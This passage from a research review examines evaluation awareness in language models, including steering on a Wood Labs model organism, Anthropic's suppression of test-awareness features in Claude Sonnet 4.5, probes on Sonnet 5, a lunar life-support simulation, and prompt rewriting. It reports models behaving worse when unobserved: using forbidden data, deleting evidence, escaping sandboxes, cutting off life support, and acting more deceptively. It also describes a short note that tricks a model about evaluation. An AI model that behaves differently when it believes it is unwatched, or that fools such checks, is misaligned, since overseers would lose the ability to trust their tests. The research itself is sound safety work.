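Hua and colleagues built their steering direction from the original Nemotron, using the 16 pairs of prompts that Heidari and colleagues later reused. Steering the trained model towards deployment made it write code as if it were deployed, even when the prompt mentioned Wood Labs. The original model had not been trained on the Wood Labs documents, so the direction could not simply be a detector for the company's name.

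Kroiz and colleagues repeated the steering on the model after the document stage. Steering towards evaluation made type hints more common and steering towards deployment made them less common, both with and without written reasoning. The increase is useful evidence because crudely disrupting the model might make it omit optional notes from its code but would be unlikely to make it add them.

UK AISI also studied a simpler version of the model, whose training documents said only that evaluators prefer professional code with type hints and users prefer simple code. This model used type hints about 70% of the time under evaluation and 12% in deployment, and in nearly all of the extra cases it also wrote that it was being evaluated. Steering might therefore have worked only by preventing such remarks. But when UK AISI told the model to answer without reasoning, it still used type hints about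 25% of the time under evaluation and 11% in deployment, so some of the effect doesn't depend on the model writing anything about evaluation.

Heidari and colleagues provide some evidence that a direction taken before further training can still work afterwards. It comes from the Olmo 3 models, whose developers published versions from several stages of training. The directions from the three later stages were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The similarity between the base model's direction and that of the first later stage was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one. The original Nemotron had already been trained beyond the base stage, so its direction probably changed fairly little during the additional training.

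### Does the company name act through the signal?

The steering result is good evidence that the general signal influences type hints in the trained model, but weaker evidence that the company name influences the signal.

To see why, let *e* be the strength of the test signal, and let *m* be 1 if Wood Labs appears in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model's tendency to write type hints is

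*T = a·e + b·m*.

If the name acts through the test signal, it raises *e*, and *b* is zero. If the model has learned a separate association between Wood Labs and type hints, the name does not change *e*, and *b* is positive. Steering towards deployment subtracts *c* from *e*, which lowers *T* by *a·c* in both cases. Strong enough steering would therefore suppress the type hints even if the name had no effect on the test signal.

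A more decisive experiment would hold *e* at the value it has without the company name. The name's effect should then disappear if it works through the signal, and remain if it works another way. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* uses a similar method in other models. The researchers found neurons whose activity changed when a model wrote about being tested, and fixed each one at its average activity over the rest of the reasoning.

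Some indirect evidence favours a route through the signal. *Some short prompts can still trick an eval-aware model organism* reports that adding "INFO: Not evaluation" to the user's message reduced type hints from 82% to 29%, even with Wood Labs still in the system prompt. Hua replicated the effect with somewhat different numbers. The post presents this as a weakness because the model was supposed to resist such claims, and it is less useful for comparing ways to suppress evaluation awareness if a short note can suppress it. According to the post, the main steering result still stands.

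The same finding makes it less likely that the model associates Wood Labs directly with type hints. If it did, a note about evaluation could restore the normal rate only by pushing the test signal below its normal level by just enough to offset that association. If the name works through the test signal, the note only has to cancel the name's effect, and the rate should return to about 26%, which is close to what happened. It would help to know the rate with the note but without Wood Labs, because a rate far below 26% would mean that the note also suppresses type hints for some other reason.

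A conversational note saying "You're deployed now" didn't change the behaviour, but a short note that looked like system output did. The post suggests that the training examples covered too narrow a range of phrasings. If so, the model had learned to disregard particular ways of claiming deployment, which looks more like matching phrases than judging how far to trust the user.

### A trained response with no new cue

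In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to give a particular response, but without a planted cue. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about the X100 series, a fictional family of models that print the section sign (§) whenever they believe they are being evaluated. A second stage trained the model to print the sign without discussing evaluation in its reasoning. Neither stage taught the model what an evaluation looks like, so it had to rely on whatever it already used to recognise one.

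Donnelly and colleagues then steered this model with a direction built from the original Qwen model using the Hua recipe. They compared the effect with that of a sentence in the system prompt. In every condition, the system prompt told the model that it belonged to the X100 series. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the section sign.

| Prompts | No steering | Steered to evaluation | Steered to deployment | Told "evaluation" | Told "not evaluation" |
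|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 90.6 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 99.9 | 100.0 | 79.1 | 99.8 | 0.5 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat (real user messages) | 14.8 | 37.5 | 0.9 | 62.1 | 0.2 |

Steering moved the response in the expected direction, so the main finding holds for another model and another arbitrary behaviour. But the effect was weakest where the model's own cues were strongest. On MMLU, steering towards deployment left the section sign in more than 90% of answers, while a statement that this was not an evaluation removed it from nearly all of them. Donnelly and colleagues limited the steering strength to avoid damaging the model's performance, so stronger steering might have a larger effect.

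If benchmark questions trigger the section sign by raising the signal along this direction, the prompts that trigger it should score higher on the evaluation side. Donnelly and colleagues tested this with the signal measured just before the model began to reason. The AUROC was about chance on WildChat (0.477) and on two collections designed to study evaluation awareness (0.44 to 0.50). It reached 0.931 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, but the first word of the prompt alone gave 0.973 there.

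So steering along a direction can change a behaviour even if ordinary cues don't produce that behaviour through the direction. This weakens the case that cues act through the signal wherever the evidence is successful steering, including in the Wood Labs model. The poor scores don't rule out a shared signal, since a prompt's topic and style also affect its position along the direction and could hide a small difference. The effect of "not evaluation" suggests that some broader judgement controls the section sign, but that the 16 pairs capture only part of it. Alternatively, the model may have learned to read that sentence as an instruction to leave the sign out.

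The second stage of training complicates any claim about natural cues. Donnelly and colleagues built its examples from benchmark answers that contained the section sign and WildChat answers that didn't, which probably strengthened any link between benchmark format and the sign. Across 3,176 prompts, the sign tracked one kind of evaluation cue much more closely than another. It was more likely where the original model had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.42), but slightly less likely where it had remarked that somebody seemed to be testing its conduct (−0.09).

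### Models with nothing planted

Steering is harder to interpret in models without a planted behaviour, because nobody knows in advance how their behaviour would differ in a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that the effects of steering on safety-related behaviour varied in size and direction across models.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, applied the Hua recipe to an unmodified Qwen3-32B. They chose 55 harmful prompts that made the model mention testing especially often and sampled 500 answers to each. Steering towards deployment sometimes removed every mention of a test from the answers to a prompt, so the direction affects what a model says about evaluation even if the model has had no special training.

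Steering towards evaluation also changed which kind of test the model mentioned. Without steering, 28.9% of the answers that mentioned testing described only a test of ability, such as following instructions, and 43.9% described only a test of safety, such as whether the model would refuse. With steering, these shares were 57.0% and 19.4%. The unsteered model refused 42.6% of the time when it mentioned only a test of ability and 79.8% of the time when it mentioned only a test of safety.

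These shares don't show that steering changed the model's judgment of any particular prompt, because steering also changed which answers mentioned testing at all. Still, they fit Donnelly's finding that the section sign follows test questions rather than suspicion about somebody's motives. A direction built from the phrase "AI evaluator" may relate more to exams than to attempts to trap the model. Hua's coding tasks would not reveal this, because type hints are appropriate in any programming test.

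Zhuang and Aranguri also cite a 2026 replication by Read and colleagues in which unrelated control vectors could suppress evaluation awareness as effectively as dedicated ones. This is a serious problem for studies that measure only how often a model mentions a test, since almost any disturbance might reduce such remarks. It matters less when steering can both increase and decrease the response, as with type hints or the section sign.

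Steering can also affect a behaviour directly. In the neuron study, suppressing the test-related neurons in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, made it refuse less, even in answers that had never mentioned a test. Losing the written remarks about tests explained only 4–10% of the drop. When the researchers preserved the part of the neurons' output that pointed along a known refusal direction, about half of the lost refusals returned. So a good share of the apparent effect of evaluation awareness on safety may come from neurons that also promote refusal. A planted behaviour is less open to this problem, because type hints had no such link to evaluation in the original Nemotron.

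In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) put the type-hint rule in the prompt instead of training models on it. The only cue in the user's message was its style, either that of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, or that of an ordinary user. Models indicated an evaluation 13 to 27 percentage points more often when the message was in the researcher style. Nobody had taught them that such writing meant a test, so they had either learned this surface cue in ordinary training or inferred what it meant.

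Even when the system prompt said they were deployed, models indicated that they were being evaluated 15% to 55% of the time. Baek and colleagues suggest that this awareness may be innate. A simpler explanation is that the prompts looked odd, since the researchers had randomly paired paragraphs written by GPT-5 with unrelated programming questions. Telling a model to change its code if it suspects an evaluation also gives it a reason to suspect one.

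### How a signal gets its inputs

The Wood Labs experiment still makes a shared signal more plausible. A direction that existed before the model learned the company name can override the name's effect. Because the name and the coding habit are both arbitrary, an accidental connection between them is unlikely. This supports the view that models have a fairly general representation of evaluation that can influence different behaviours.

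The model learned to treat the name as a sign of evaluation from thousands of documents that described it as one. In experiments with other invented facts, *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models adopted the facts more strongly when the documents agreed with each other and stated the facts directly, and that the documents' realism mattered much less. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that such training does not guarantee that a model believes the fact, since the model may be playing a role instead.

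Either reading can explain what the model learned. A cue-matcher could add Wood Labs to its list of markers, and a reasoner could learn that Wood Labs evaluates models and infer that a message from the company is part of an evaluation. Researchers could tell these apart by training the model on further documents saying that Wood Labs has stopped testing models and now sells furniture. The company's name should then trigger a weaker evaluation signal than before in a reasoner, but a strong one still in a cue-matcher. Hua and colleagues deliberately trained the model to treat the name as conclusive whatever else the context suggested, so we can infer little about models without that training from its failure to weigh contrary evidence.

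The experiment also cannot show what happens when a situation contains no learned sign of evaluation. Donnelly's model almost never printed the section sign in two sets of tasks that involved acting with tools, but this was probably because the planted response had failed to carry over to a format very different from its training examples. In one set, which gives models an opportunity to act against their employer, the rate was 0.2%, and it was only 0.4% when the system prompt announced an evaluation. The original Qwen model had remarked on being tested in 13.5% of its answers to the same tasks. The absence of the section sign is therefore almost no evidence of whether the test signal was high or low.

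## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its internal features for fake content

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. As its training went on, the model said more and more often during safety tests that it was being tested, although nobody had planted a test behaviour in it. Before release, Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model for what caused these remarks and tried to suppress it. The model's *System Card* (2025), which covers its capabilities and safety, describes this work.

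Researchers had noticed that models rarely do anything harmful after saying they are in a test. They could discard those runs and study the rest, but the remaining runs would still mislead them if a model can recognise a test without saying so.

### How Anthropic chose the features

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot, a copy of the model saved during post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant). They then ranked the features by how much their average activation on several sets of prompts rose from an early snapshot to the finished model. Four of the sets contained staged opportunities to misbehave: blackmail, research sabotage, financial crimes, and "synthetic honeypots", which are machine-written scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong.

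Four of the features that rose had to do with fake or artificial content:

- "Fake or suspicious content" responds to false statements and invented terms, and makes the model more likely to write words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious".
- "Fictional content and entities" makes the word "fictional" more likely.
- "Machine-generated text" responds to boilerplate, nonsense and text that looks synthetic. It promotes "lorem", from the placeholder text "lorem ipsum".
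- "Rationalism and AI safety" responds to discussions of AI safety and to writing about the Rationalist movement, whose websites host many such discussions.

"Fake or suspicious content" rose more than any other feature on the synthetic honeypots and on research sabotage. It ranked third on financial crimes and fifth on blackmail. All four features were active near the start of one blackmail scenario, which consists of staged company emails.

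On most of these sets, Anthropic measured activations over both the prompts and the model's replies. The finished model wrote about tests more often, so the features might have risen only because of its own remarks. Anthropic ruled this out on the synthetic honeypots by measuring activations over the prompts alone. However, these honeypots closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, so the rise might result from training on similar prompts and be little evidence of how the model recognises tests in general.

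Two control sets give some evidence that training did not simply make the model respond more strongly to any machine-written text. On ordinary documents from the training data, the features hardly changed. On generic chat questions, which a language model had also written, the features that rose most concerned chat layout, and "machine-generated text" was not among the top ten.

The researchers also compared models through their outputs. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. They computed

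*amplified logits = new + α · (new − old)*,

where "new" is Sonnet 4.5 and "old" is an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4. Setting α to 0 gives Sonnet 4.5, and setting it to 1 exaggerates whatever has changed since Sonnet 4. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often and earlier. In one example it called the scenario an attempt to pressure it, although Sonnet 4.5 itself had not recognised a test. Anthropic took this as a hint of awareness that the model doesn't voice. It is also what one would expect if training had only made the model readier to say such things.

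### What happened under suppression

For the main experiment, Anthropic assembled 14 directions. Four were the features above. The researchers found another six by less systematic methods, such as checking which features were active when the model mentioned a test. The labels for these six include "fantasy / fiction", "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God".

The last four directions came from contrasting prompts, as in the Wood Labs study, but each used only one pair. One pair contrasted "The following is a fictional scenario" with "The following is a real scenario", and another contrasted a hypothetical situation with a current one. Only the other two pairs mentioned testing. One of these, "Testing vs. Conversation", contrasted an assistant undergoing testing in a simulated conversation with one simply having a conversation.

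The researchers then steered against each direction at every token. The table shows the results on three of the scenario sets.

| Scenarios | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, most effective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

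On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions significantly reduced remarks about testing. The effect on behaviour was much less consistent, and suppressing most directions led to misbehaviour in 1–5% of scenarios or in none. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved less than unsteered Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage scenarios.

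As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random features at the same strength. Remarks about testing fell less, and the model never misbehaved. This is good evidence that the misbehaviour isn't caused merely by a large enough disturbance. The evidence is weaker for the directions built from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic did not set those to the same length as the features, and a longer vector disturbs the model more.

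The samples are also small. A result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so directions that produced one or two bad actions can't be distinguished from those with no effect. A rate of 8–9% is hard to attribute to chance, but it is the highest of 14 attempts, and the researchers had chosen the steering strength to make the effects as large as possible without garbling the output.

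Suppression had a stronger effect on an earlier snapshot. It removed nearly all the snapshot's remarks about testing, and the snapshot's misbehaviour on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that some of the improvement during later training was independent of evaluation awareness. This seems right, because the same kind of suppression worsened the finished model's behaviour less.

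Anthropic repeated the experiment in automated audits, where another model sets up a scenario over many turns and scores the result. Across 50 audit prompts, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the fictional-scenario direction increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were clearly larger than those of random features. In one audit, the model had to train a content filter and had access to real user data marked "Do Not Use". Without steering, it left the data out. When the "fake" feature was suppressed, it used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy.

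### What a label can show

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes the features as representing something about the "artificial or test-like nature" of the blackmail emails. This phrase conflates two properties. If the label is right, a feature for fake content represents artificiality. Treating it as awareness of being tested assumes that the model goes from "this looks fake" to "this is a test", and the cue-matching and inference readings disagree about that step.

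A feature's label may also be wrong. Anthropic's researchers labeled the four features by hand after looking at examples. They did the same for a feature they called "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", which rose more than any other on the financial crimes scenarios. Sexual roleplay has no obvious connection to financial crime, so the feature may respond to roleplay of any kind. In that case, the researchers chose too narrow a label because of the examples they saw.

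"Fake or suspicious content" is similarly ambiguous. The honeypots are stories about wrongdoing, such as deleted audit evidence, falsified revenue, and payments that influence a recommendation. A feature that promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious" could be responding to the fraud in the story rather than to signs that the story is made up. Suppressing it might then make the model less alert to wrongdoing, so the model would behave worse even if it was no more or less likely to think the scenario was a test.

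This can't be the whole explanation, because suppressing "Testing vs. Conversation" also changed behaviour, and the prompts behind that direction contain nothing about fraud. In one honeypot, the model works for a company that has been giving proprietary material to students, and a gap in the logging allows it to delete the evidence. The unsteered model refused without mentioning a test, but it deleted the files when this direction was suppressed. This is limited evidence that the unsteered model recognized the test without saying so, because it comes from a single transcript and, as Anthropic noted, the steering might just have impaired the model's reasoning.

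To use a feature as a measure of evaluation awareness, one would have to see how it behaves when artificiality and testing come apart.

| Situation | Signal for being tested | Signal for artificial content |
|---|---|---|
| Contrived test | high | high |
| Realistic test that the model recognises | high | low |
| Ordinary real use | low | low |
| Real but odd conversation | low | high |

Anthropic's prompts for Sonnet 4.5 cover the top row of the table well. The two control sets stand in for ordinary use, although one was machine-written and neither contained real work with tools. No prompts cover the two rows that would distinguish between the columns.

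Real but odd conversations would be easy to collect. A user might forward a phishing email and ask whether it is genuine, a novelist might want help with a scene of corporate blackmail, and a programmer might paste in a database full of placeholder names. If the "fake or suspicious content" feature were as active in these conversations as in the honeypots, researchers should not call it a signal for being tested. Realistic tests are harder to use, because low activation might only mean that the model did not recognise the test. Researchers would need tests that look real but the model recognises for some other reason, such as having seen the task before.

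A feature that behaved as the right-hand column describes would show what this particular experiment had suppressed, but one that matched the left-hand column would still leave both readings possible.

### Did suppression reveal deception, or make the model compliant?

Anthropic found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well in order to pass its tests and would behave differently if it thought it was unobserved. The steered model mostly complied with harmful instructions or followed scenarios that led it towards misconduct, and did not pursue goals of its own. None of the features that changed most over training concerned deception or secrecy. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more salient.

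The missing deception features are weak evidence, as Anthropic grants, since a model could use a feature it already had. The kind of misbehaviour is better evidence. In the audit about user data, the model openly stated that it was breaking the rules, which would be strange for a model that had been waiting for a chance to get away with misbehaving. The deleted files fit less well, because the model destroyed evidence of its own misconduct. But it did so as one of a series of routine tasks, without reasoning about the deletion, and Anthropic thought it might have been taking every action the scenario made available.

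If suppression mostly made the model more compliant, the model may have stopped taking the scenario for a test and so lost a reminder to be careful, as Anthropic suggests. Or the steering may have lowered a general wariness that applies not only to tests but also to scams, manipulative requests and contrived stories.

The general-wariness explanation seems at least as likely for the "fake" feature, and random features are the wrong control for testing it. On the synthetic honeypots, the feature that rose second most was "AI refusal and cautious response language". If suppressing that feature produced the same misbehaviour, awareness of tests would hardly be needed to explain it. The neuron study of QwQ-32B found such an overlap between awareness of tests and refusal. Anthropic argues that its directions are unlikely to include anything about ethics, because neither the paired prompts nor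 the features refer to good or bad conduct. This argument is convincing for the prompts, but less so for a feature that promotes the word "fraud".

The results from Sonnet 4.5 count against the explanation that a model behaves better when it could do more real harm. If that were so, pushing the model away from "fictional" and towards "real" should have made it more careful. Instead, the model became less careful.

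Hua, who led the Wood Labs study, compares Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling honeypots. Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Steering against similar directions again reduced these remarks, but this time it had little effect on misbehaviour. Hua guesses, without much confidence, that the change in training made Opus 4.5 rely less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave.

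If so, the link between the test signal and good behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 may have come partly from its training. A model that repeatedly meets contrived temptations and learns to resist them could easily learn to be cautious whenever a scenario looks contrived. That would favour cue matching for this model. But the comparison is only suggestive, because Opus 4.5 is a larger model and differed in other parts of its training. Hua also notes that Anthropic steered only at the middle layer and never eliminated the remarks, so some awareness may have remained.

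A reader of Hua's post suggested building the direction from pairs that differ only in whether they are tests. Each pair would consist of a real user request and a close imitation of it. A direction built this way would be much less likely to capture fiction or fraud. Hua doubted that the open models of the time could tell such pairs apart.

### Tests built from real sessions

Anthropic later tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 5, but measured the signal instead of steering with it. In the summary of that model's *System Card* (June 2026), Anthropic states that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", and that evaluation awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. The detailed results support the first claim for some tests but not for others.

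The researchers used three directions. They built the first from the same "Testing vs. Conversation" prompts as before. The second contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted agents that change their behaviour when observed with agents that don't. For each transcript, they sampled 300 tokens from the assistant's side, took the highest score on each direction and averaged the three scores. They also asked Sonnet 5 at the end of each transcript how likely the transcript was to be a synthetic evaluation.

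Anthropic compared three groups of audits with real sessions in which its staff had used Claude Code. Both methods worked best on fully synthetic audits, in which another model had invented the scenario and written every user message and tool result. But this group was not matched to the real sessions in format. It included audits of all kinds, many of them plain conversation, while every real session involved coding. A probe could therefore do well by detecting code or the look of genuine tool output.

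The audits most similar to real sessions were those Anthropic had made by continuing or reconstructing a real session. The probes could not distinguish these audits from real sessions. For this pair of groups, the signal behaved more like a detector of artificial content than of tests. However, a model trying to infer whether a session was a test would probably fail here too if the imitation contained no clues.

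Even this comparison is flawed, because other models wrote the assistant's side of the original real sessions, whereas Sonnet 5 wrote its own side of the audits. Anthropic found that the probes gave higher test scores to real sessions written by other models than to ones Sonnet 5 had written. This raises the real group's scores and might hide a difference between the groups. When Sonnet 5 rated the sessions itself, it gave lower test scores to those written by other models, which may be why its ratings, unlike the probes, picked out the derived audits. A fair comparison would have the same model write the assistant's side in both groups.

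Invented scenarios that ran in a real coding sandbox were compared with Sonnet 5's own sessions, and the model's ratings did not distinguish between them. Working tools seem to have been enough to make an invented story pass as real, at least when the model gave a numerical rating afterwards.

### Whether the signal predicts what models say

Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 6% of its audit transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the later Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

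Mythos 5.2 also behaved better than its predecessors in at least one kind of test. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Anthropic ran over 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, while voicing less suspicion that it was being tested. Suspicion may still explain Mythos 5.2's improvement, as it may for Sonnet 4.5, but a model can evidently reach a low rate without voicing as much of it.

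It is unclear how much such remarks reveal about a model's internal signal. Anthropic examined this in the early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished model mentioned tests too often to leave enough answers that didn't mention one. Without steering the model, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of the 100 honeypots and checked whether the four features predicted its behaviour. Measured on the prompts alone, the features only weakly predicted whether the model would mention a test. Among answers that didn't mention one, they predicted misbehaviour a little better than chance. However, every prompt was a honeypot, and a signal that is high on all of them can't explain much of the difference between them.

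The connection was weaker still in Heidari and colleagues' August 2026 study of six open models. They had GPT-5.4 rate how clearly each model's 3,000 answers to MASK prompts showed awareness of a test. The probe's best rank correlation with these ratings was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B, where a random direction reached 0.134. In four of the six models, the probe did worse than the random direction. Reading the activations at the end of the answer, after the model had written any remarks about being tested, did not help.

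The low correlations are partly a matter of arithmetic. Between 94% and 99.8% of the answers, depending on the model, showed no awareness at all. If a share *p* of answers mention a test, and a probe ranks every one of them above all the others, the rank correlation is still only

*√(3p(1 − p))*.

This ceiling is about 0.07 for Nemotron, where *p* was 0.17%, and about 0.41 for Olmo 3 32B, where *p* was 6.1%. A correlation below 0.19 is therefore weaker evidence against the probe than it sounds, especially for Nemotron, where there was almost nothing to predict. The comparison with random directions is more informative, because the same ceiling applies to them. It suggests that the probe is a poor predictor of when these models will speak up, at least within one benchmark.

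Heidari and colleagues still changed the model's remarks about testing by steering along the same direction, perhaps because the steering was so strong. At full strength, their steering vector was as long as the model's average activation, probably far longer than any shift a change of prompt would cause along that direction. Steering that strong can bring out remarks about testing even if the direction plays only a small part in producing them naturally.

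## Simulated environments with cues removed, reworded or announced

Researchers can change what a model reads instead of steering the model. They have removed telltale details from a simulation, reworded test prompts to resemble real requests, and told models either that they were deployed or that they were in a test.

### Removing cues from a simulated lunar habitat

Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put language models in charge of life support for four people in a simulated lunar habitat. The simulator is a modified version of BioSim, which originated in NASA research. In each four-hour shift, the agent reads the habitat's sensors, inspects equipment and writes a report. From the seventh shift on, it also receives messages meant to persuade it to abandon its duty to the crew.

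The experiment only tests that duty if the agents treat the habitat as real. In early runs they did not, and they mentioned in their reports which details had given the simulation away. Habdank then corrected those details. A real habitat could have produced some of these cues but not others.

| Cue | Correction | Could a real habitat produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps counted from zero | Calendar dates | Yes, some machines count time from start-up |
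| Placeholder names for sensors and crew | Realistic equipment names and the names of living astronauts | Yes for sensors, hardly for crew |
| Two readings in one shift with the same timestamp | A clock that advances with each reading | Only if the system returned a stored reading |
| Reporting conventions typical of BioSim | Conventions hidden from the agent | Only if its builders had copied BioSim |
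| Equipment readings of zero on the first shift | 24 simulated hours of running before the agent starts | Hardly, with four living people inside |
| Crew members who briefly vanished from their compartments | Bugs fixed | Only through a sensor fault |
| Files that labelled the attack as test material | Access restricted | No |

Timestamps that start at zero and placeholder sensor names look synthetic, but a real plant could have both, so an agent that treats them as proof of a simulation is probably matching cues. Readings of zero while the crew is alive, or people who vanish, conflict with how a habitat works. To notice such a conflict, an agent must know what the readings should be, which is closer to inference.

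Even the zero readings are ambiguous. The agent that noticed them reported that the simulation "has not ticked", a programmer's way of saying it hasn't taken its first time step. A model that has read a lot of simulation code could recognise this starting state without thinking about the crew. The agent that identified BioSim may have remembered it, as models remember benchmarks. Habdank lists the cues but doesn't say how often agents mentioned each one, and reports only the combined effect of the corrections, so we can't tell which correction mattered most.

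After the corrections, agents stopped calling the habitat a simulation in their reports. Across 672 episodes (complete runs of the experiment), only three reports contained the words "simulation", "simulator" or "simulated". All three came after the hostile messages had begun, and the agent did not claim to be in a simulation in any of them. In one, the agent cited the plant's physical consistency as a reason to disbelieve the messages. This is only one report, but the agent seems to have been making an inference, because it used the behaviour of the whole plant as evidence about a claim.

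### Reports are not beliefs

Habdank cautions that the corrections changed what agents wrote in their reports but cannot guarantee that an agent believes the habitat is real. Some models' reasoning traces support this caution. The table shows the episodes in which a trace contained a simulation word during the first six shifts, before any hostile message.

| Model | Episodes with a simulation word in the trace |
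|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 11 of 140 (8%) |
| Grok 4.7 | 54 of 72 (75%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14 of 69 (20%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25 of 74 (34%) |

None of these words occurred in the system prompt or in any tool result, so the models introduced them. Anyone who read only the reports would have concluded that Grok 4.7 thought the habitat was real. The Claude models and GPT-5.6 returned no traces, so they can't be checked this way. The traces are only indirect evidence of belief, because an agent might write "simulation" while thinking about a model of the plant, or recognise the simulation without writing the word.

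In 52 of the 54 Grok 4.7 episodes, the word first appeared during the first shift, so whatever prompted it was visible almost at once. It may have been the premise itself. A model that knows nobody lives on the Moon has good reason to suspect a simulation, however realistic the timestamps are. The gap between Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.6 may also exist because Grok 4.7 ran at its highest reasoning setting and wrote more than twice as much. Length alone can't explain it, though, since Grok 4.7 also used simulation words about ten times as often per 10,000 characters.

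Replacing placeholder names with those of living astronauts may have given a careful reasoner more evidence of a simulation. The correction removes a surface cue but adds a claim that a well-informed model could recognise as false, since these people do not live on the Moon. A model that relies on surface cues should find the astronauts' names more convincing than the placeholders, whereas one that reasons carefully might find them less convincing than ordinary invented names. Researchers could test this by running the same habitat with placeholder names, invented names and astronauts' names, and comparing how often references to a simulation appear in the traces.

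Noticing a simulation is also different from suspecting a test, and counting simulation words measures only the first. In Habdank's results, noticing a simulation had little visible connection to behaviour. When the system prompt presented the hostile messages as the agent's own commission, all six Grok 4.7 agents cut off life support, and five of them had already mentioned a simulation. When it presented identical messages as coming from a peer, five of six again mentioned a simulation, but none cut off life support.

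### Rewording prompts until a probe scores them as real

Devbunova's format transplant made real requests look like benchmark questions. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, did the reverse and made test prompts look more like real requests. They started with 371 role-playing scenarios, each of which gives a model a character to play and has one honest and one deceptive reference answer. Their method had three steps:

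1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each prompt. Its instructions were to keep the facts and intent, drop labels, headings and bullet points, and merge the scenario and the question into one conversational paragraph.
2. Nguyen's probe scored the versions using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers kept the version that scored as most like deployment, or the original if no version scored higher.
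3. Six models answered both the original and the chosen version. Other language models then classed each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal by comparing it with the reference answers.

The average probe score rose from 0.056 to 0.073, and the share of prompts above the cut-off for deployment rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. When the researchers perturbed sentences at random instead, the share was 15.1%. Nearly three quarters of the prompts still counted as tests after the rewriting, but the models' answers changed a great deal. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

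| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +16.7 | −39.1 | +22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.2 | −35.6 | +22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +31.5 | −29.1 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.1 | −23.5 | +18.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +7.8 | −22.6 | +14.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +1.4 | −2.7 | +1.4 |

The fall in deception was statistically significant in every model except GPT-OSS-20B. According to the abstract, Claude Opus 4.1 had the largest fall, but the results for individual models show larger falls for Llama and Gemini. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models behave differently when they perceive a test, and that they are more prone to deception under test conditions, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they think they are being tested.

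The conclusion depends on what the probe detects. If it mostly detects layout, as the evidence on benchmark formatting suggests, choosing the highest-scoring version means choosing the one that looks least like a benchmark. The score would rise even if no model represented the prompt as any more real. The probe also measured only Llama's activations, so the study has no internal measure of whether the other five models represented the prompts as tests.

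Xiong and colleagues report that behaviour changed more when the probe score rose more. We would expect this if the probe detected a sense of being tested, but also if the prompts that lost the most formatting had changed the most in other ways. A more informative control would be to also test the models on the lowest-scoring of the seven versions. If deception fell just as much with those, the probe score would explain little of the drop.

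The rewriting also seems to have changed the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumours about a co-worker named Emily, so lying is in character when a colleague asks about her missed deadlines. In the chosen version, a user says that they are competing with Emily for a promotion and asks what to say to make her look bad. The model is now advising a real person on how to deceive someone, rather than playing a liar. Many models would refuse or recommend honesty even without considering whether the situation was a test.

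The researchers checked all 371 rewrites by hand and judged that they kept the original intent. The rewrite about Emily does keep the intent to harm her, but it removes the model's role in that harm. The instructions were to turn the question into one the user asks directly, so many other prompts probably changed in the same way. This change could explain much of the fall in deception and the rise in refusals.

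Xiong and colleagues combine the changes into a score that they call awareness elasticity:

*AE = (1/N) · Σ Tᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ / 0.3*.

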